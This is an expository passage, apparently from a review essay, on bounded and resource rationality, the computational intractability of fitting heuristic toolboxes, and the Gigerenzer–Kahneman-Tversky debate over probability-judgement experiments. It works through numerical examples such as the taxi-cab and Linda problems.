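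A bounded-optimal program doesn't have to know that it is the best one or put a value on its own thinking. Such a program is usually very hard to find, so Russell and Subramanian, who proposed bounded optimality as an aim for AI design, also defined a looser standard. A program meets this standard if running it on a machine faster by some fixed factor would let it match the best program on hard enough problems.

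### The resource-rational formula

Lieder and Griffiths (2019), in *Resource-rational analysis*, apply the same idea to the human mind. They do so partly because infinitely many mental mechanisms could produce any given behaviour, and assuming that people make the best use of limited resources narrows the candidates. The psychologist John Anderson had earlier tried to derive behaviour from a person's goals and environment, with minimal assumptions about computing limits. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, note that his successors sometimes took "minimal" to mean "none". Resource-rational analysis includes these limits from the start.

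Singhi, Mohnert and colleagues (2023), in *Toward a normative theory of (self-)management by goal-setting*, write the theory as two formulas:

h* = argmax E[RR(h, E, B)], over all h in H_B

RR(h, E, B) = E[u(result) | s₀, h, E, B] − E[cost(t_h, ρ) | s₀, h, E, B]

- **h** is a heuristic, and **h\*** is the one the person should use.
- **B** is the person's brain, and **H_B** is the set of heuristics that this brain can carry out.
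- **E**, inside the brackets, is the environment. In front of a bracket, E means an expected value.
- **s₀** is the situation in which the person starts.
- **u(result)** is how much she values what the heuristic gets her.
- **t_h** is how long the heuristic takes, and **ρ** stands for the mental resources it ties up in that time.
- **cost** is what she could have gained by using the time and resources for something else.

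So the best heuristic has the largest expected benefit after subtracting the expected cost of running it.

### How many scenarios to imagine

Suppose the seller has to accept an offer or wait for another, and one choice will leave her $1,000 better off than the other. Waiting has a 70% chance of being the better choice. She couldn't state this figure, but when she imagines how the next few weeks might go, waiting turns out better in 70% of the scenarios. Her heuristic is to imagine a fixed number of scenarios and go with the majority. Imagining each one takes $10 worth of her time.

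If she imagines three, at least two of them will favour waiting with probability 0.784. Her chance of making the better choice is therefore 0.784 × 0.7 + 0.216 × 0.3, or about 61%. Other numbers of scenarios give these results, where the value is measured from what she would have after the worse choice:

| Scenarios imagined | Chance of the better choice | Value before costs | Value after costs |
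|---|---|---|---|
| None (toss a coin) | 50.0% | $500 | $500 |
| 1 | 58.0% | $580 | $570 |
| 3 | 61.4% | $614 | $584 |
| 5 | 63.5% | $635 | $585 |
| 7 | 65.0% | $650 | $580 |
| 9 | 66.0% | $660 | $570 |

She does best by imagining five scenarios, though this is only a dollar better than imagining three. If each scenario cost $20, she should imagine just one, and if each cost $2, she should imagine fifteen. If she could imagine unlimited scenarios for free, she would always wait, and would be right 70% of the time.

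This calculation uses the 70% figure, which she doesn't know. If she did, she could wait without imagining anything. She can use the formula only to choose a policy for many decisions, before she knows the details of any of them. Suppose that across all her decisions, the chance that the first option is better is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. She then makes the better choice 66.7% of the time with one scenario, 70% with three, 71.4% with five, and 75% with unlimited scenarios. If each scenario costs $10, three are best. A single scenario provides two thirds of the improvement over a coin toss that unlimited scenarios would. In 2014 the psychologist Edward Vul and his colleagues similarly concluded that a few samples, and often only one, are enough when each takes time.

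### Anchoring as a result of saving time

When people estimate a number, their answers tend to stay too close to the number they started from. This effect, called anchoring, is one of Tversky and Kahneman's best-known examples of bias. In 2018 Lieder, Griffiths and two colleagues derived it from resource rationality. In their model, a person starts at the anchor and makes a series of small random adjustments, which on average move the estimate closer to the one that unlimited thought would give.

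A simplified version shows why she stops early. Suppose a neighbour's house sold for $20,000, and with unlimited thought the seller would value hers at $15,000. She starts at the neighbour's price, and each adjustment closes a fifth of the remaining gap. Adjusting takes effort, so she does it only if it reduces her error by at least $500. Four adjustments shrink the gap from $5,000 to $4,000, $3,200, $2,560 and then $2,048. A fifth would reduce it by only about $410, so she stops at $17,048. If she required a reduction of at least $700, she would stop at $18,200.

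The full model reproduced ten published findings about anchoring, including that rewards for accuracy affect the bias differently depending on whether people thought of the anchor themselves or an experimenter supplied it. This is broad coverage for one model, but researchers already knew the findings when they built it. Two later experiments provide stronger evidence because they varied the costs of time and of errors separately. People adjusted less when time cost more and more when errors did, with both kinds of anchor. The experiments confirmed the direction of these changes but don't show that people made the optimal number of adjustments, because anyone who saves effort in a roughly sensible way would change in the same direction.

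The approach can also produce advice. In an experiment by Singhi and colleagues, 441 people recruited online managed a simulated farm with several interacting variables, including crowding, which grew out of control if nobody dealt with it early. The researchers modelled a manager who plans only one step ahead, and used a computer to search for the intermediate goal that would help such a manager most. The resulting goal included reducing crowding to zero. Simulated managers given this goal first scored 0.696 on average, compared with 0.069 for those who pursued the final goal directly. The goal also improved the performance of human participants.

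### Deciding how to decide

Todd and Gigerenzer's objection to Stigler, that counting costs makes the problem harder, applies here too. The seller now has to work out the best number of scenarios as well as the best choice. That calculation also takes time, so perhaps she should first decide how long to spend on it, and so on without end.

Supporters of resource rationality reply that people solve the harder problem approximately, using heuristics, and use another heuristic to choose among them. This stops the regress, but only because at some level the mind no longer optimises.

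In practice the regress may do little harm, because less is usually at stake at each further level. In the table, imagining one scenario or nine instead of five costs the seller only about $15, so it would be a mistake to spend more than $15 worth of time choosing between them. Bounded optimality handles the regress more neatly, because the best program includes whatever habits of thought work well on average and can use them without first working out whether they are justified. But finding that program, whether through programming, evolution or years of practice, could be very hard.

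### Costs and probabilities the theorist has to supply

If researchers choose the costs after seeing what people do, they can make almost any behaviour look optimal. Suppose an observer knows the seller's 70% figure and watches her imagine one scenario. He can call this optimal by assuming each scenario costs her between $17 and $80. If she imagines three, he can assume a cost between $11 and $17, and if five, between $7 and $11.

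Researchers can guard against this by setting the costs themselves. In the task used for *Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice*, all the payoffs start out hidden, and participants pay a fixed fee to reveal each one. The order of their clicks shows how they search. But the fee covers only information, so a researcher can still explain any remaining departure from the optimum by assuming that participants were also avoiding mental effort.

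The expected values in the formula also require probabilities, which come from a model of the environment. Participants on the simulated farm had such a model, because a diagram showed them exactly how every variable affected the others. A seller who doesn't know what might happen to the housing market has no such diagram. *Embodied Heuristics* argues that Simon wanted to study how people decide under this kind of uncertainty.

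This objection holds when nobody can estimate how well a rule will do. But it also applies to the toolbox, because a researcher who claims that tallying suits an environment needs evidence of how often it succeeds there. Records of past decisions can supply that evidence, and could also supply the expected values in the resource-rational formula.

### How a mind picks the right tool

The toolbox theory also faces the problem of deciding how to decide, because a seller who can use take-the-best, tallying and "try a dozen" still has to choose one of them. *Adapting the Adaptive Toolbox* (Sweers, 2015) collects researchers' suggestions for how people make this choice. The situation often rules out most of the tools. For example, nobody can use the recognition heuristic to choose between two cities they have heard of. A higher-order heuristic might choose among the tools that remain, or people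 might learn from experience which ones work well, a possibility that later experiments tested. Sweers notes that the theory doesn't specify which, if any, of these mechanisms people use.

Even fitting one tool to its environment can be hard. In 2006 Michael Schmitt and Laura Martignon showed that no fast general method can find the best cue order for take-the-best, or even guarantee an order close to the best. Their result, like the others below, assumes that P ≠ NP, which is standard in computer science but unproven. Sweers's conclusion that take-the-best is unlikely to have adapted to its environment goes too far, because the theorem only rules out a fast method that comes close in every environment. An easy method could still come close in many of them. On the German cities, simply ordering the cues by validity came within two percentage points of the best possible order.

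### Why fitting a whole toolbox is hard

Otworowska, Blokpoel and colleagues (2018), in *Demons of Ecological Rationality*, extended the question to a whole toolbox. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2019), in *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox*, restate their theorem and give a simpler proof. They define an environment as a list of situations. In each situation some events occur and others don't, and some actions are satisfactory. Each heuristic is a fast-and-frugal tree, which checks events one at a time, takes an action at the first match, and falls back on a default action if nothing matches. Another tree of the same kind chooses which heuristic to use. The ecological rationality of toolbox T is the share of situations it handles well:

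er(T) = (situations in which T picks a satisfactory action) / (all situations).

The task is to find a toolbox, within set size limits, whose ecological rationality (er) meets a given minimum. With ten possible actions and five events, Rich and colleagues count about 56 million toolboxes, and with 40 events, more than there are elementary particles in the universe. But a large number of candidates doesn't by itself make a search hard, since a person can find a name in a long alphabetical list without reading most of it.

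The proof shows that anyone who could always find a good toolbox quickly could also solve a problem that computer scientists already believe has no fast general solution. That problem, called dominating set, is like placing fire stations so that every village either has one or is next to a village that does. Suppose five villages, A to E, lie in that order along a road. Stations at B and D are enough. A simple way to turn this into a toolbox problem is to create one situation for each village, in which the events for that village and its neighbours occur:

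| Situation | Events that occur | Satisfactory action |
|---|---|---|
| A | a, b | act |
| B | a, b, c | act |
| C | b, c, d | act |
| D | c, d, e | act |
| E | d, e | act |
| None of the villages | none | wait |

The tree "if b occurs, act; otherwise, if d occurs, act; otherwise wait" is right in all six situations because stations at B and D cover every village. No tree that checks only one event can be right every time, because no single station can cover all five villages. The same correspondence holds for any map, so finding the shortest perfect tree is at least as hard as finding the fewest stations.

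A person can do this by eye with five villages, but with 60 there are 2⁶⁰ ways to choose which villages get a station, and checking a thousand every second would take more than 36 million years. Faster methods exist, but, as with Selten's consistency checks, none is known to stay fast on every large case.

Problems at least this hard are called NP-hard. The theorem supports the claim that, assuming P ≠ NP, no method is fast in every environment. Many environments may still be easy. This claim is weaker than the one in Radboud University's press release *Hard to solve a Rubik's cube?* (2017), which states that the time needed to solve any NP-hard problem grows exponentially with its size.

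Rich and colleagues tested several assumptions that might make the task easier. It stays hard even if a good toolbox is certain to exist, if the toolbox contains only one heuristic, or if there are only two actions. It also stays hard if the environment changes by only one event, action or situation at a time. Otherwise, someone could start with a tiny environment, quickly repair the toolbox after each small addition, and so solve the original problem quickly. A small change in the environment can require rearranging the whole toolbox, so a process that makes one small improvement at a time can get stuck.

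### When the task becomes manageable

Sweers proved that a toolbox can adapt in a reasonable time under certain restrictions on the environment. It is an empirical question whether real environments meet those restrictions and whether learning or evolution takes advantage of them.

One condition that helps is for the rule to be very frugal, because a search for a short rule is feasible while a search for a long one may not be. Suppose there are 100 events and two actions. Each step of a tree checks whether one event has or hasn't occurred and names an action, so there are 100 × 2 × 2, or 400, possible steps. A tree with two steps and a default action can take 400 × 400 × 2, or 320,000, forms, and a computer could try them all. With ten steps there are about 2 × 10²⁶ forms.

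It also helps if decisions fall into separate kinds. If 20 kinds of decision each need their own two-step tree, someone who can tell the kinds apart can fit the trees one at a time and has only 6.4 million to check, while someone who had to try every combination of 20 trees would face about 10¹¹⁰. But dividing decisions into the right kinds is itself part of the problem of choosing a tool. Rich and colleagues proved in 2020 that evolving a mind made entirely of specialised modules is also intractable in general.

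In the same paper they extended the result to resource rationality, since evolution would also have to supply the good heuristics it relies on. They found the opposite for a classical utility maximiser, which is easy to evolve but intractable to run. So the toolbox and resource rationality both reduce the computation each decision needs by leaving more work to whatever process built the mind. This weakens the common argument that the toolbox is more plausible than Bayesian theories because its rules are easy to use.

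### Is "good enough" enough?

Rich and colleagues' theorem holds for any fixed minimum level of performance above zero. It therefore applies even if evolution and learning only have to find a good toolbox rather than the best one.

A low minimum success rate can still make the task trivial in ordinary environments. If there are two actions and exactly one is right in each situation, always taking the action that is right more often succeeds at least half the time. Finding that action only requires counting how often each one is right. So when the minimum is 50% or less, the hard cases must involve more than two actions, or situations in which no action works. Rich and colleagues don't say how common such environments are.

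Rich and colleagues compare the suggestion that evolution was simply lucky to explaining 100 tails in a row by saying that a fair coin happened to land that way. Such luck is possible, but a good explanation would show why the result was likely. Evolution would also have to be lucky repeatedly, because environments keep changing. Random search doesn't avoid the difficulty either, since under another standard assumption a fast random method would imply a fast non-random one.

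People and dogs catch flying objects by running so that their angle of gaze stays constant, which replaces a difficult calculation with a simple rule. But researchers chose this task and others like it partly because a simple rule works well on them, so such cases can't show that most thinking relies on heuristics, or how people came to have the right ones. A student project, *The Plausibility of Evolving an Adaptive Toolbox* (2015), simulated evolution in populations of fixed size and in populations that could die out, and did not find that a toolbox plausibly evolved in either. This is weak evidence, because such results can depend heavily on how a programmer sets up mutation and selection.

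The strongest reply to the theorem is that it concerns the worst case, while evolution took place in only one world. Rich and colleagues accept this, and ask toolbox theorists to specify what makes that world easier. The computer contests provide part of an answer. Take-the-best needed only a handful of examples in them, so fitting a single rule to a single task is often easy. The harder problem, which the contests didn't test, is whether a mind could learn which of dozens of rules to use in each of thousands of situations.

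### Formal models from 2025 and 2026

Recent formal work has mostly aimed to describe limited agents more exactly. Standard models of an agent with partial information assume that it forms its beliefs rationally from everything it has observed. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) makes forming a memory part of the model. For example, a modeller could let the house seller choose how many past offers to spend time writing down, and make her later decisions depend only on her notes. The framework also lets a modeller split some problems into stages and solve the last one first, which makes an optimum easier to compute but doesn't show that the seller could find it herself.

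Li, Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Quantifying Bounded Rationality*, used Lean, a program that checks proofs, to verify a model of satisficing with blurred thresholds. A strict satisficer gives an acceptable offer a value of 1 and any other offer 0. Li and colleagues allow these values to be off by up to ε, and prove that if ε is less than ½, only one threshold can fit the values. For example, if the threshold could be either $14,000 or $16,000, an offer of $15,000 would need a value within ε of both 1 and 0, which is impossible when ε is below ½.

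The computer check guarantees that the theorems follow from the definitions, but not that the definitions make sense. Li and colleagues evaluate an uncertain prospect by adding ε times the width of the whole range to the probability of passing the threshold. In their example of a product rated from 0 to 10, this adds 1 to the probability, so the total can exceed the highest value the consumer gives to any product. The model also leaves out the cost of searching, which was Simon's main reason for proposing satisficing.

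*A Cognitively Grounded Bayesian Framework for Misinformation Susceptibility* (Madhyastha, 2026), presented as work in progress, also uses mental samples. It models a news reader who judges a claim by recalling a few similar ones. Vivid and repeated claims come to mind more easily, so a reader who recalls only a few should tend to believe a falsehood she has met many times. This would explain a known bias, the illusory truth effect. But Madhyastha mainly tested whether the model could sort true claims from false ones, which doesn't show whether people who recall fewer examples are easier to mislead.

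### Substance or method

Riedl (2022) argues in *Rationality as Relevance Realization* that the axiomatic and ecological approaches belong in one framework, which accounts for the resources that computation uses. Much of the dispute does seem to be about method. Supporters of resource rationality assume that people use their resources well and derive a strategy to test, while toolbox researchers start with a strategy that people seem to use and look for the environments in which it works. Both expect people to rely on simple rules, and need to explain how people choose among them.

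Even the claim that ignoring information can improve accuracy fits the resource-rational formula. If thinking took no time or effort, the best heuristic would be the one with the best expected result, and on a small sample that could be tallying. Whether tallying is best depends on which other methods the brain can carry out, such as the intermediate models that beat tallying in Parpart and colleagues' tests. Toolbox researchers and their critics also disagree about which methods those are, but that disagreement is about the brain rather than about what makes a decision good.

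The main substantive disagreement concerns situations in which nobody has usable probabilities. The expected values in the formula are then undefined, so a rule has no optimum to approach, but a defender of the toolbox can still say that one rule has worked better than another so far. When usable probabilities exist, the programmes differ most clearly in what they predict when the cost of thinking changes. If the seller suddenly has more time, resource rationality predicts that she will consider more scenarios if the extra accuracy is worth it. A seller with a fixed stopping rule would carry on as before, unless the extra time led her to switch rules.

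## Experiments on probability judgement: error or misapplied standard

Starting in the 1970s, Tversky and Kahneman gave people short problems about probability and found that most gave the wrong answer. Many psychologists concluded that people reason badly about probability. Gigerenzer objected that people do much better when the same information comes in a different form, and that some of the answers scored as correct aren't clearly right. Gigerenzer (1991) argued that most of the supposed errors don't violate probability theory.

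### The taxi-cab problem

A cab hits someone at night and drives off. In this city, 85% of the cabs are green and 15% are blue. A witness says the cab was blue. When the court tests him in similar light, he identifies each colour correctly 80% of the time. What is the probability that the cab was blue?

The usual answer is 80%. Bayes' rule gives about half that:

P(blue, given that he says "blue") = (0.15 × 0.80) / (0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20) = 0.12 / 0.29 ≈ 0.41.

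The city has so many green cabs that the witness's mistakes about them outnumber his correct reports of blue ones. People who answer 80% seem to ignore the base rate, which is the 15% of cabs that are blue. Others multiply 15% by 80% and answer 12%, which accounts for the base rate but leaves out the green cabs that the witness would mistakenly call blue.

Now suppose the witness sees 100 cabs, 15 blue and 85 green. He says "blue" for 12 of the blue cabs and 17 of the green ones. So he says "blue" 29 times and is right 12 of those times, and 12/29 is again about 41%. The reader only has to add 12 and 17 and then divide 12 by the sum.

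Psychologists call counts like these natural frequencies. They come from a single group of cases and keep the proportions in which those cases occur. The figures "80 of every 100 blue cabs and 20 of every 100 green cabs" wouldn't help in the same way, because they leave out how rare blue cabs are.

### How much the format matters

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, gave 15 problems of this kind, including the cab problem, to 60 students in Salzburg who didn't know Bayes' rule. They wrote four versions of each problem, and each student answered two of them. For the cab problem, the versions come to this, with the share of Bayesian answers averaged over all 15 problems:

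| Format | Information given | Bayesian answers |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities, three figures | 15% chance that a cab is blue; 80% chance he says "blue" if it is, 20% if it isn't | 16% |
| Probabilities, two figures | 29% chance he says "blue"; 12% chance he says "blue" and the cab is blue | 28% |
| Counts, three figures | 15 of 100 cabs are blue; he calls 12 of those 15 blue, and 17 of the 85 green ones | 46% |
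| Counts, two figures | He calls 29 of 100 cabs blue; 12 of the 100 are blue and he calls them blue | 50% |

An answer counted as Bayesian only if it was right to within rounding and the student's written working showed a suitable method, which ruled out lucky guesses.

Base-rate neglect is only one of several ways people go wrong. In the version with probabilities and three figures, 69 of the 433 answers were Bayesian, and 67 just repeated the figure that corresponds to the witness's 80%. Across all four versions, the most common mistake was the one that gives 12% in the cab problem.

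Giving a percentage of a group ("80% of blue cabs") instead of a single-case probability ("an 80% chance") doesn't help people reach Bayesian answers. In a second study, 15 students gave 60 Bayesian answers with group percentages and 66 with single-case probabilities. Counts do help doctors, though. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) found that 46% of physicians' answers to diagnostic problems were Bayesian when the information came as counts.

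Later research confirms the effect but finds lower success rates. McDowell and Jacobs (2016), in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?*, presented a meta-analysis of twenty years of studies. In the version they published in 2017, 24% of people solved the problems when given natural frequencies, compared with 4% when given probabilities. The Salzburg students may have done better partly because they spent over an hour on their first session and wrote out their reasoning. Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, replicated the effect with 342 college students, but the frequency format mainly helped those who were good with numbers.

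### Why counts help

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage offer an evolutionary explanation. They imagine an experienced doctor in a society without writing. She has seen 1,000 people, 10 of whom had a certain disease. Eight of those 10 had a particular symptom, as did 95 of the other 990. When a new patient has the symptom, she can estimate the chance of disease from the two symptom counts alone, as 8/(8 + 95), or about 8%. She can ignore the base rate because the counts already reflect it. If human minds evolved to learn from cases in this way, people should find counts easier than percentages, which are a recent invention.

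The rival explanation is that counts make it easy to see that one group is part of another. The 12 blue cabs are among the 29 that the witness calls blue, and a person who notices this can work out the answer. Sirota, Juanchich and Hagmayer compared the two explanations in *Ecological rationality or nested sets?* and found that differences in how people think predict how well they do on these problems. This finding fits the rival explanation better, since an automatic, evolved skill should depend less on careful thought. Chapman and Liu's result about numeracy also fits the rival explanation better.

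On either explanation, failing with percentages doesn't show that a person is unable to combine a base rate with new evidence. But whoever prepared the counts has already done part of the calculation by multiplying 15% by 80%, so her success with them is weak evidence that she would cope with a laboratory report that uses percentages.

### Linda

Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. As a philosophy student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. Is it more probable that she is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement?

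About 85% of people choose the feminist bank teller. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so this breaks the conjunction rule:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A).

The error becomes much rarer when researchers ask how many of 100 people like Linda are bank tellers, and how many are bank tellers and active feminists. *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics* (Gigerenzer, 1996) puts the rate at 20% or less, citing experiments by Klaus Fiedler and others. Someone who has just written that five of the 100 are bank tellers is unlikely to write that ten are feminist bank tellers. Later work suggests that mentioning a group of 100 matters more than asking for counts, since errors also fall when the question mentions such a group but asks for probabilities.

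Gigerenzer also argues that many people who choose the feminist bank teller are interpreting the question sensibly. "Probable" can mean "plausible" in ordinary English. In several studies, between 20% and 50% of participants seemed to take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is not a feminist. On that reading the two options don't overlap, and probability theory allows either to be more probable. Another 10% to 20% seemed to read the "and" as an "if", so that the second option meant that Linda is a feminist if she is a bank teller.

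These readings probably explain much of the 85%, but not all of it. Tversky and Kahneman also had people bet on which short sequence of colours would appear in a series of die rolls, where one sequence contained another. The shorter sequence must appear whenever the longer one does, yet many people bet on the longer one. This lowered their chance of winning, whatever they thought "probable" meant. Gigerenzer replies that Fiedler largely removed this error too by asking for frequencies, which shows how to prevent the error but doesn't make the original bets correct.

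### Lawyers and engineers

In a 1973 study, Kahneman and Tversky gave participants personality sketches said to be drawn at random from a set describing 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. For each sketch, participants estimated the probability that the person was an engineer. One sketch contained nothing relevant to the person's profession, so the answer should have been 30%, but the median answer was about 50%.

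The right answers for the other sketches are unknown, because nobody knows how likely each one is to fit an engineer compared with a lawyer. The researchers could still test whether people used the base rate. They told a second group that there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. If a sketch is four times as likely to fit an engineer as a lawyer, Bayes' rule gives a 63% chance that the person is an engineer when there are 30 engineers, and 90% when there are 70. The two groups gave nearly the same answers.

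In 1988 Gigerenzer, Wolfgang Hell and Hartmut Blank repeated the study but let participants draw the sketches from an urn themselves. The participants' answers came closer to Bayes' rule. When participants were only told that the draw was random, they again made little use of the base rate.

One possible reason participants ignore the base rate is that they don't believe what experimenters tell them. The proportion of engineers in the set matters only if the sketch was drawn at random from that set. Vranas (2000), in *Gigerenzer's normative critique of Kahneman and Tversky*, answers that participants who suspect a lie still don't know the reason for it, and so have no grounds for ignoring the base rate. This seems too strict. A participant who thinks a psychologist made up the sketch has little reason to treat the 30% base rate as relevant, and 50% is then a fair guess.

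Gigerenzer and the psychologist David Murray suggested that participants could also have taken the instructions as a hint that the answer lay in the sketch. The experimenters had told them that a panel of experts had been very accurate at the same task, and promised a bonus for matching the experts. Vranas accepts that this might explain the participants' answers, but denies that it justifies relying on a sketch that contains no useful information.

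### Description and experience

Drawing from an urn is a simple way of learning from experience. In a decision from description, someone tells the chooser the possible outcomes and how likely they are. In a decision from experience, she has to learn this by trying the options or watching what happens. A house buyer who reads in a survey that there is a 10% chance of subsidence decides from description, while a neighbour who has watched the street for years relies on experience.

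In experiments with gambles, people who read the odds tend to choose as if rare outcomes were more likely than they are, while people who learn the odds by sampling tend to choose as if rare outcomes were less likely, partly because their samples are small. If an outcome has a 10% chance on each draw and a person draws seven times, the probability that she never sees it is 0.9⁷, or about 48%. She may choose sensibly given what she has seen and still be wrong about the risk.

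Experience therefore reflects the base rate, as it did for the doctor without books, but it may include too few cases to reveal a rare danger. The 1995 experiments avoided this problem by describing the cases to students in a finished tally. The students' success therefore doesn't show how well they would have learned from encountering the cases one by one.

The chapter *Cognitive Illusion Controversy* follows Simon and the psychologist Egon Brunswik in holding that researchers should study thinking under the conditions in which it usually operates. This is a good reason not to draw conclusions about everyday reasoning from a few written puzzles. But percentages are now part of everyday life too, and it matters whether the patients and jurors who have to interpret them can do so.

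### The 1996 exchange

Kahneman and Tversky answered Gigerenzer in *Psychological Review* in 1996, and he replied in the same issue. Kahneman and Tversky's best argument was that judgements of frequency can be badly biased too. In one of their studies, people estimated how many seven-letter words in a passage would end in "-ing", and how many would have "n" as their sixth letter. They gave higher estimates for "-ing", although every seven-letter word ending in "-ing" has "n" as its sixth letter.

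Gigerenzer replied that the effect seems to depend on separating the two questions with other tasks, or on putting them to different people, so it may be that nobody contradicted themselves at any one moment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about preferences, which can differ over time because people change their minds. But this reply defends people only against the charge of inconsistency. The two average estimates can't both be accurate, and accuracy is the standard Gigerenzer prefers.

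Gigerenzer also complained that Kahneman and Tversky had misrepresented him. He had never claimed that asking for frequencies removes every error, and he and his colleagues had published models predicting when frequency judgements would go wrong. The two sides also disagreed about how much of the base-rate error remains when people learn from a series of cases. Kahneman and Tversky cited an experiment on diagnosing diseases by Mark Gluck and Gordon Bower as showing that people had "no regard" for base rates, but Gluck and Bower had written that people underused base rates rather than ignoring them.

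Overconfidence is a harder case for Gigerenzer. Of the answers people say they are 90% sure of, perhaps 75% are right. Gigerenzer and colleagues found that this overconfidence disappeared when they asked people how many questions they had answered correctly. But overconfidence in individual answers can still do harm, even when people estimate the total well. Kahneman and Tversky imagine a surgeon who tells some patients she is 99% confident of a complete recovery, and is right about only 75% of them. Each patient has to decide about one operation, so the surgeon's ability to estimate her overall success rate would be little comfort.

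Gigerenzer's strongest argument was that Kahneman and Tversky's labels can explain opposite results after the fact, so they don't predict which one will occur. Kahneman and Tversky attributed base-rate neglect to "representativeness", the habit of judging by resemblance. If people had instead given the base rate too much weight, a researcher could have said that they had anchored on it. This criticism holds even if every error is real, and Vranas, who defends the use of the word "error", thinks Gigerenzer is on the right track. Supporters of the toolbox can fairly be asked for predictions too, since they haven't settled how people select a heuristic.

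### Whether a single case has a right answer

Some statisticians define probability as a frequency over many repeated events. On their view, "the probability that Linda is a bank teller" has no meaning, because there is only one Linda. Gigerenzer used this to argue that psychologists shouldn't assume that the conjunction rule applies to judgements about her.

Vranas replies that a person can still be more or less confident that Linda is a bank teller, and that arguments for consistency, such as the Dutch book argument, apply to that confidence. He adds that some standards would apply even if confidence couldn't be measured in numbers. For example, it would still be unreasonable to be highly confident both that Linda is a bank teller and that she isn't.

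Kahneman and Tversky defended the conjunction rule by noting that most people think a person is more likely to die within a year than within a week. Gigerenzer answered that for a patient already close to death, a sensible person might say "within a week", taking the choice to be between this week and the rest of the year. On that reading, the week isn't part of the other period, so the rule doesn't apply and the example isn't an exception to it. The example does show that experimenters should check how people understand a question.

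In his reply to Vranas, Gigerenzer (2001) raised the better objection that a single event doesn't come with a reference class, the group of cases to compare it with. If an estate agent gives a house a 30% chance of selling this month, she could mean that 30% of all houses in town sell within a month, or that 30% of houses at that price do. The correct figure depends on the group, and people who hear only "30%" will supply a group of their own. So there may be no single correct probability for Linda. The conjunction rule still holds, because feminist bank tellers can't outnumber bank tellers in any group.

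### When the official answer is uncertain

Even the 41% in the cab problem depends on the assumption that the witness judged colour the same way in the street as in the court's test. In 1983 the psychologist Michael Birnbaum pointed out that, in Tversky and Kahneman's 1980 wording, half the cabs in the test were blue, compared with 15% of those in the street. A witness who knows that blue cabs are rare might want a clearer look before calling one blue.

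Signal detection theory shows how much this could matter. It treats the witness as seeing a blurred colour and deciding how blue it must look before he says "blue". Suppose the blur follows a bell curve of the same width for both colours, and the witness sets his threshold to make as few mistakes as possible. If 1,000 cabs pass him in the street, he will call about 64 of the 150 blue cabs and about 26 of the 850 green cabs "blue". When he says "blue", he is therefore right 64 times out of 90, or about 71%.

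Bayes' rule gives 41% if the witness keeps the same threshold, but can give 71% if he adjusts it. In the second case, the participants' 80% is closer to the truth than the experimenters' 41%, though mostly by luck, since few participants can have worked this out. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1982 wording, the court tested the witness under the same circumstances as on the night of the accident. Vranas acknowledges that even this version has a definite answer only if the witness didn't change his threshold, for example by being more careful in court. Vranas concludes that researchers must check their assumptions before they apply a rule, not that statistics offers conflicting rules.

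If researchers randomly assign people to different versions of a problem and one group does better, the difference between the versions is the likely cause. But supporters of either standard can accept such results. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage can take the improvement with counts as evidence that people reason well when they have suitable information. A defender of coherence can answer that the versions are logically equivalent, so a person who gives 80% for one and 41% for the other is inconsistent. Testing more participants wouldn't settle the disagreement, because both sides agree about what people do.

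Evidence about whether people achieve their goals would be more useful to someone who judges reasoning by its results. In *Towards a Theory of Adaptive Rationality?*, Polonioli (2015) agrees with Gigerenzer's side that goals matter more than formal rules. But he finds a great deal of evidence that people often fail to achieve their practical goals or form accurate beliefs, and argues that Gigerenzer's side hasn't reconciled its optimism about human reasoning with this evidence.

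## Experiments on which decision rules people use

We can often learn little from a person's answers about how she reached them. Suppose she has to predict which of two shares will be more profitable, using four yes-or-no cues, such as whether the share price has been rising. Four cues can form 16 patterns, which gives 120 pairs of shares with different patterns. If the cues have validities of 0.80, 0.75, 0.70 and 0.69, take-the-best picks the same share as a Bayesian calculation that combines all four cues in 112 of those pairs. Someone who saw only her choices in those 112 pairs couldn't tell which method she was using.

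### Telling the rules apart

Researchers therefore look for pairs on which the rules disagree. In one of the other eight pairs, the best cue favours one share and the remaining three cues favour the other. Take-the-best picks the first share, while tallying and the Bayesian calculation both pick the second.

Any single answer could be a slip, so researchers collect many answers and ask which rule makes the whole series most probable. Suppose take-the-best and weighted adding give different answers on 20 pairs, and a person follows take-the-best on 16 of them. If she uses take-the-best and slips one time in five, the probability of her answers is 0.8¹⁶ × 0.2⁴. This is nearly 17 million times as high as if she used weighted adding with the same slip rate, and about 47 times as high as if she guessed at random.

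This comparison covers only the methods that the researcher included. Someone who used take-the-best for 16 pairs and weighted adding for four could give the same answers. The researcher also needs a theory of when people slip. Heck (2017) tested the idea that people using take-the-best slip more often when they have to check more cues, and found evidence against it when all the cues were on display.

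Another method is to hide the cues and record which ones people look up. Someone using take-the-best should start with the most valid cue and stop at the first one that differs. But Rieskamp (2008), in *The importance of learning when making inferences*, points out that a person who adds up weighted cues could search in the same order and stop once the remaining cues can't change the result. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, she would always stop where take-the-best does.

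Response times can also help test which rule people use. Bröder and Newell (2008), in *Challenging some common beliefs*, describe a reanalysis in which people whose choices fitted take-the-best took longer when the rule required them to recall more cues. This suggests that they stopped at the first useful cue. Atun, de Gardelle and Usher (2026), in *Contrasting holistic-compensatory with probabilistic heuristic strategies in multi-attribute decisions*, use both choices and response times to compare weighted averaging with heuristics.

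### Charging for information

*Assessing the empirical validity of the "Take-The-Best" heuristic* (Bröder, 2000) reports four experiments. Some participants in each experiment did not use the rule. In the last two, participants played a stockbroker who could buy up to four cues before choosing between two shares. Bröder classified about 65% of participants as take-the-best users when information was expensive, and about 15% when it was cheap or free.

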